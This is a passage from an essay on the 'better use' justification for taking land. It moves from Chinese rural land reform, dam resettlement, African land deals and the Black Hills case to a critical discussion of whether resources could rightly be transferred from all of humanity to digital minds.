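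Direct leasing is potentially the most important change because it lets villagers bargain over an urban price. The earlier trials were small. According to the Asia Society, pilots that began in 33 counties in 2015 had transferred about 360,000 *mu* at market prices by 2019, or 0.1% of the country's rural non-agricultural land. The 2026 legal study reports that rules still vary by place on whether villages may lease land inside planned urban areas, where it would usually be most valuable. The law covers only land that official plans already assign to business, so a village cannot simply lease out its rice fields for flats.

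Leasing by a collective can also harm its members. In 2011, residents of Wukan, a village in southern China, protested a land deal in which corrupt village officials had taken the profits. The Lincoln Institute describes the deal as outside the expropriation system. Ending the government's monopoly helps ordinary villagers only if they can control the people who sign leases for them.

### After the property boom

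China's property slump has weakened local governments' main financial incentive to expropriate land, which is revenue from land sales. That revenue peaked at 8.7 trillion yuan in 2021 and fell to 4.15 trillion in 2025 (Chen, 2026, *Chinese Local Gov'ts Log Double-Digit Drop in Income From Land Sales*). It fell by at least 13% each year from 2022 to 2025. In the first ten months of 2026, it was 1.85 trillion yuan, down 25.8% from the same period in 2025, according to finance ministry data (Chen, 2026, *逼近20万亿元！详解前10月全国财政数据*).

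A local government has less reason to take more village farmland if it can no longer sell the land for much more than it costs to acquire and prepare. But it then has less money for compensation and social insurance, and more reason to keep whatever profit remains. An economist interviewed by Chen expected falling land revenue to increase pressure on local debt and reduce investment in infrastructure. He also recommended buying back idle land and cutting unnecessary supply, which suggests that some places had already converted more land than they could use.

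Changes to the housing market may further reduce demand for land. In late August 2026 the central government moved to end a system that let developers collect buyers' money long before finishing their homes. Al-Eqtisadiah's *إصلاح الإسكان في الصين يفاقم أزمة إيرادات مبيعات الأراضي* (2026) describes a land auction scheduled in Beijing for the following month, with a minimum price of about $1 billion. Three developers had shown interest, but the organisers cancelled the sale after only one arrived ready to bid.

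A claim that a taking will put land to better use fails most clearly when the land then stands empty. Chinese law has had a partial remedy since at least 1998. If a builder leaves converted farmland unused for two consecutive years, the government is to take back the use right without compensation and return formerly collective land to its collective for farming. Different rules apply to land for property development in urban planning areas, so many of the sites left empty by the slump may not go back to the villages.

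The central government has also made it riskier for officials to convert too much farmland. Xinhua's *China adopts new law to protect farmland* (2026) reports that a law taking effect in January 2027 will require officials' records on protecting farmland to be reviewed when they leave their posts. The country aims to keep at least 120 million hectares of farmland. The law may spare some villages from expropriation, but its purpose is to secure the food supply, and it gives farmers no new right to refuse a taking or to lease out their fields for a more profitable use.

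## Whether the reasoning extends to a whole community, a people or humanity

An ordinary taking leaves the owner in the same country, and often in the same town, with money to buy another house. Nothing in the better-use argument limits it to takings of that size. If a more productive user can displace a household, the same reasoning might displace a valley, a nation or everyone alive. Judges seldom discuss what would stop it, because the takings they see meet the relevant conditions almost automatically. The way eminent domain works suggests at least four:

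1. One sovereign governs both the owner and the new holder. Neither the United States nor Canada, for example, could condemn the other's shore of the Lake of the Woods.
2. The owner belongs to the public that benefits, so she gets back part of the gain as a citizen.
3. Money can replace most of what she loses.
4. She has somewhere to go, with land, work and neighbours outside the project.

### A valley under a reservoir

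A dam that floods a valley usually meets the first condition, and the residents are at least nominally part of the public that will use the electricity. The conditions about money and having somewhere to go are harder to meet. The sociologist Michael Cernea, who wrote the World Bank's policy on involuntary resettlement in 1979, estimated in *IRR* that development projects were displacing about 15 million people a year in the first decade of this century, up from about 10 million a year in the previous two decades.

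Cernea's model lists eight ways in which displacement makes people poorer. They can lose land, jobs, homes, social standing and common property such as forests and pasture. They can also fall ill or go hungry, and their community can break up. These losses compound each other. A family might grow maize on its own field, graze goats on common land and rely on cousins next door when somebody is ill. Compensation for the field replaces only the first of these, and Cernea notes that planners usually overlook the common land and pay nothing for it.

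The size of the taking also affects how much land the compensation will buy. Suppose a reservoir floods 2,000 hectares belonging to 1,000 families, and each family receives the market price of its two hectares. If only 500 hectares are for sale nearby, the families will bid against each other and most will end up with less land than they had. A market price that is accurate for one family moving alone is therefore too low when all of them have to move at once.

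According to Cernea, most people displaced by such projects become poorer. In *The Future of Large Dams*, Scudder (2005) surveyed 50 dams and found that living standards fell in about four-fifths of the cases with adequate data and improved in only three. Cernea argues in *For a New Economics of Resettlement* that compensation alone falls far short of repairing such losses.

He presents the model as a warning that planners can act on, and does not conclude that governments should never move a community. Planners can replace land with land, rebuild houses and social networks, and give the displaced a share of the project's benefits. Sometimes they can build the dam elsewhere instead. A taking of this size could therefore meet all four conditions, but the government would have to rebuild a community, which costs much more than buying its fields.

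Large land deals in Africa cast more doubt on whether the people who lose land belong to the public that benefits. In much of the continent, communities hold land by custom while the state claims legal ownership of all unregistered land, so officials can lease a village's land to an investor as if it were empty. In the 1970s and 1980s, a Tanzanian state company displaced tens of thousands of Barabaig herders to grow wheat. The government had classified their pasture as unoccupied because they grazed it in rotation. In such a case, the government can avoid the question of whether a better use justifies a taking, because officially no one's land has been taken.

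*The Dispossessed* (Dries, 2026) studied how people responded to 1,391 land deals in 38 African countries between 1997 and 2025. It compared places where the deal went ahead with places where it collapsed for reasons on the investor's side, and excluded collapsed deals if there was evidence that residents had resisted them. Areas near completed deals had about 1.5 more protests or riots a year, a 158% increase over the earlier average of 0.94. The increase was largest when domestic investors acquired community or state land to grow food. People near completed deals also trusted their traditional leaders less, and more of them voted for opposition parties.

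Protests measure anger, so these results do not show how much poorer anyone became or whether the farms produced more than the land had before. They are evidence against the idea that residents see themselves as part of a public that gains from the transfers. Domestic investors provoked stronger protests than foreign ones, which suggests that residents do not accept a transfer just because the new landholder is from their own country.

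### The Black Hills

The Sioux, also known as the Oceti Sakowin, are a group of related nations on the northern Great Plains. In the Fort Laramie Treaty of 1868, the United States promised them "absolute and undisturbed use" of a reservation covering about half of what is now South Dakota, including the Black Hills. The treaty required three-quarters of the adult men to sign any later cession of this land.

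Prospectors soon entered the hills to look for gold. According to the Supreme Court's opinion in the later lawsuit, President Ulysses Grant secretly decided in 1875 that the army should stop resisting them. A government commission offered the Sioux $6 million for the hills, or $400,000 a year in rent, but their leaders refused to sell for less than $70 million. War followed in 1876. The army took the weapons and horses of the Sioux who surrendered, which left them dependent on government food. Congress then refused to fund any more rations until the Sioux gave up the hills. Only 10% of the adult men signed the resulting "agreement", but Congress made it law in 1877.

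The Sioux could not sue over the Black Hills until Congress passed a special act in 1920, and they lost in 1942. They won in *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians* (1980), with only Justice William Rehnquist dissenting. The U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that Congress can manage a tribe's property as its trustee or take it by eminent domain, but cannot do both at once. As trustee, Congress could exchange the land for something of equal value, but it had never tried to match the rations it provided to the value of the hills. It had therefore taken the land and owed just compensation.

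The government pointed out that it had eventually spent at least $43 million on rations, well above the hills' 1877 market value of $17.1 million. Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for the majority, agreed with the lower court that the deciding factor was the obligation Congress thought it was assuming at the time. He also concluded that Congress had provided the rations in return for depriving the Sioux of "their chosen way of life", not as payment for the hills.

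Calling the 1877 law a taking greatly increased the award, because the Sioux could claim interest only for an unconstitutional taking. Interest at 5% a year raised the total to about $102 million, which implies simple interest. Annual compounding would have raised it to roughly $2.6 billion by 1980.

But a taker who pays compensation also keeps the land. PBS (2011) reports that the Sioux have never collected the money, because they say the hills were never for sale and accepting payment would amount to selling them. The government holds the award in trust. Nauman, a journalist writing for Buffalo's Fire, reports speculation that it has grown to more than $1 billion. When CNN asked the government in 2025 to disclose the balance, the Oglala Sioux Tribe objected. Its president, Frank Star Comes Out, said the tribe would never sell its "holy lands" for money, though he thought the tribes would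 discuss other ways to resolve the claim.

The $70 million demand of 1875 suggests that some leaders would then have sold, which complicates this position. But they named that figure while miners were invading the hills, and under the treaty they could not have sold without the consent of three-quarters of the men. The tribes' refusal of the award for more than 40 years is better evidence that money cannot replace the loss, since someone holding out for a higher price would normally have settled by now. However, it is evidence of the views of the tribes' governments, not necessarily those of every member. When the Oglala objected to CNN's request, they warned that disclosure would help individuals press for the money to be paid out.

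The taking also failed the conditions of a common sovereign and a shared public. The United States had dealt with the Sioux by treaty, as one nation deals with another, and then broke its promise by statute. Congress did not make all Native Americans citizens until 1924, so many of those who lost the Black Hills in 1877 could not vote for the Congress that took them.

Returning land avoids the problem of putting a price on it. In June 2026, all nine tribal nations in South Dakota voted to develop a bill that would return federal land in the Black Hills (Perez, 2026, *Tribal Nations in South Dakota push forward Black Hills proposal*). Supporters also want to protect the area from mining and water pollution (Rooney, 2026, *Tribes working to get Black Hills land returned*). The proposal covers only federal land, so it would presumably not evict private owners who live there.

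### Consent to relocation and to cession

Article 10 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007 by 144 votes to four, would have required the consent that Congress did not obtain. It forbids governments to remove indigenous peoples from their lands by force. Relocation requires their "free, prior and informed consent" and an agreement on fair compensation, with the option of returning where possible. The 1876 agreement could not have met this standard, because those who signed it did so to get food and therefore did not consent freely.

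In Calabresi and Melamed's terms, Article 10 protects a people's place on its land with a property rule, whereas eminent domain protects an ordinary owner with only a liability rule. Article 10's protection is weaker in practice because the declaration is not a binding treaty, and the United States voted against it before endorsing it in 2010. Article 46 also allows limits on the declaration's rights where these are strictly necessary to respect other people's rights or meet a democratic society's most compelling needs. A government could argue that a dam to prevent famine meets this test, but it would struggle to argue that a gold mine does.

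Grotius reached a similar rule about consent from a different starting point. In the chapter *On secondary acquisition of property by the act of man* (Cambridge University Press, 2013), he held that a state may not hand part of its people to another ruler unless that part agrees. He reasoned that a limb can be amputated to save a body because it has no life of its own, whereas the parts of a state existed before they joined it. He thought they had joined for good, without giving the rest a right to cut them off. In his view, a state could more freely cede uninhabited land.

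As with eminent domain, Grotius inferred what the founders of a society had intended. He thought they had agreed to give up property for the public good but not to let the majority trade them away. The distinction is plausible because someone who loses a field can still claim compensation as a member of the society that took it, while a group that the state has given away has lost the membership on which such a claim depends.

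Grotius's rule protected some peoples much less than others. *Sovereignty* (2021), a chapter on his legal thought, explains that a ruler could hold the right to rule as property or only as a usufruct, a right to use something that belongs to another. Grotius let a ruler who owned a kingdom outright transfer all of it. He was also writing about a change of ruler, after which the inhabitants might keep their farms. It seems to follow that a people should have at least as strong a claim to refuse when a state wants the farms as well, though Grotius did not write this himself.

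### Everything humanity has

One argument in the philosophical literature concerns a transfer from all of humanity. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) suggest that conscious digital minds could one day draw far more well-being than humans from the same resources, because they might be cheap to run and copy, think much faster and feel more intense pleasure. If such minds existed, Shulman and Bostrom write, a simple utilitarian view would require humans to give them everything and to "let humanity perish" once humans were no longer useful. Shulman and Bostrom do not recommend this. They note that many ethical theories reject it, and they favour a compromise in which both groups flourish.

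*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that the paper it responds to seems to confuse a single being whose interests outweigh a human's with a group whose interests outweigh humanity's only because it has so many members. This distinction may not matter much for the better-use argument, since a road's many users can already outweigh one owner by numbers alone.

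Even if the first premise of the better-use argument is true and the new minds would use the resources better, the argument still depends on four other premises, which are about the public, the need for compulsion, compensation and the authority to decide. No court has applied eminent domain to this case, so what follows is inference from how the law treats smaller takings.

The premise that the public shares in the gain fails if humans lose everything. Supporters of the transfer could define the public as all conscious beings, but humans would belong to that public only until they died out.

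The need for compulsion is also doubtful, because a very large gain makes a voluntary deal easier. If the new minds could get a million times as much from a resource as its owners do, they could pay generously and still gain. Some people would refuse any price, but they could block only a plan that needed every resource, and it is hard to see why a plan would need that.

Compensation is impossible by definition. Money is useful because there are things left to buy, and a taker who keeps everything leaves nothing. If humans received enough to live well, the transfer would no longer be total. Shulman and Bostrom's compromise gives humans 0.01% of all resources. Suppose the resources available in future are worth a million times what humanity has now:

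| Who receives the resources | What humans have, compared with today | Value on a total utilitarian view |
|---|---|---|
| Humans receive everything | 1,000,000 times as much | Far below the maximum |
| Digital minds receive everything | Nothing | The maximum |
| Digital minds receive 99.99%, humans 0.01% | 100 times as much | About 99.99% of the maximum |

The compromise looks generous partly because most of these resources do not belong to anyone yet. Dividing unowned future wealth is different from taking homes and land that people already have.

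No legislature represents all of humanity, and greater intelligence would not give anyone else the authority to decide for everyone. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, draws on the philosopher David Estlund's point that knowing better than other people does not give anyone a right to rule them. Rost adds that people hold an authority to account by following its reasons and judging its record, and that they may be unable to do either if it is vastly more capable than they are. The owners in New London, by contrast, could at least read the plan and call their own witnesses.

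A vote would not settle the matter either. Shulman and Bostrom observe that digital minds could multiply until they controlled any election run on ordinary democratic rules, and suggest that anyone who creates copies might have to share a single vote with them. They also ask whether it would be wrong to design minds that reliably support humans' privileges. A vote in humans' favor would also mean little if humans had designed the voters to agree.

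### Consenting for later generations

Even if everyone alive agreed to give up everything, they would also be deciding for their descendants. Grotius's idea of a usufruct suggests the objection that if each generation has only the use of the earth, it cannot sell what it must pass on. The Sioux tribes' refusal reflects a similar concern, since a payment to today's members would end a claim that later members might want to pursue.

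This objection must allow a generation to make some irreversible choices, since otherwise nobody could drain a marsh or sign a permanent treaty. The descendants of those who drain a marsh still have other land and can change most of the laws they inherit, but if a transfer ended humanity, nobody would be left to reverse it.

Shulman and Bostrom discuss a strict version of the view that people who will never exist cannot lose anything. On this version, morality concerns only making existing people happy. This would remove the claims of unborn humans, but it would also remove any duty to create digital minds, and with it much of the reason for the transfer. They also note that it would leave us with no moral reason to limit climate change for future generations, which is why most people would reject it. A defender of humanity therefore cannot easily count unborn humans while ignoring unborn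 digital minds, and needs some other reason to refuse the transfer.

### Whether a large enough gain overrides the limits

A consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, can accept the earlier points about lost homes, broken communities and missing consent, and count each as a harm. On this view the harms are finite, so a large enough gain outweighs them. The simple utilitarian view that Shulman and Bostrom describe takes this reasoning to its conclusion. The reasoning also has some support in ordinary practice, since most people would let a government flood a village without its consent if that were the only way to save a city.

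The opposing answer is that consent, membership and a lawful authority are conditions of legitimacy, so a larger gain cannot make up for their absence. Rost explains this with the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom, which holds that people are unfree if somebody has uncontrolled power over them, even if that person treats them well. A ruler who takes everything from a people and then achieves extraordinary things with it has still ruled them without right.

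*Sioux Nation* offers some support to each side. Blackmun did not accept $43 million of later spending as an excuse for what Congress had done in 1877, which fits the view that good results do not make a taking legitimate. But the Court's remedy was money, which treated the broken promise as a debt the government could pay off. The tribes rejected that remedy by refusing the award.

The flooded village is a hard case for anyone who thinks consent is always required. One reasonable response is to allow an exception for preventing disaster but not for improving a tolerable situation. The better-use argument is normally about improvement. A city could manage without the office park, and the United States could have managed without the gold in the Black Hills. A strict utilitarian would not accept this distinction, because on that view failing to create an enormous good is as bad as losing one.

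The two views differ most clearly over the last 0.01%. Shulman and Bostrom give several reasons for leaving it to humans, including the risk of moral error, respect for other moral views and the avoidance of conflict. Those are good reasons for anyone who is uncertain or needs others to cooperate. But a utilitarian who was certain of the calculation and strong enough to ignore everyone else would still gain slightly by taking it. Only someone who thinks humans are entitled to refuse has a reason to leave it to them regardless of the calculation.
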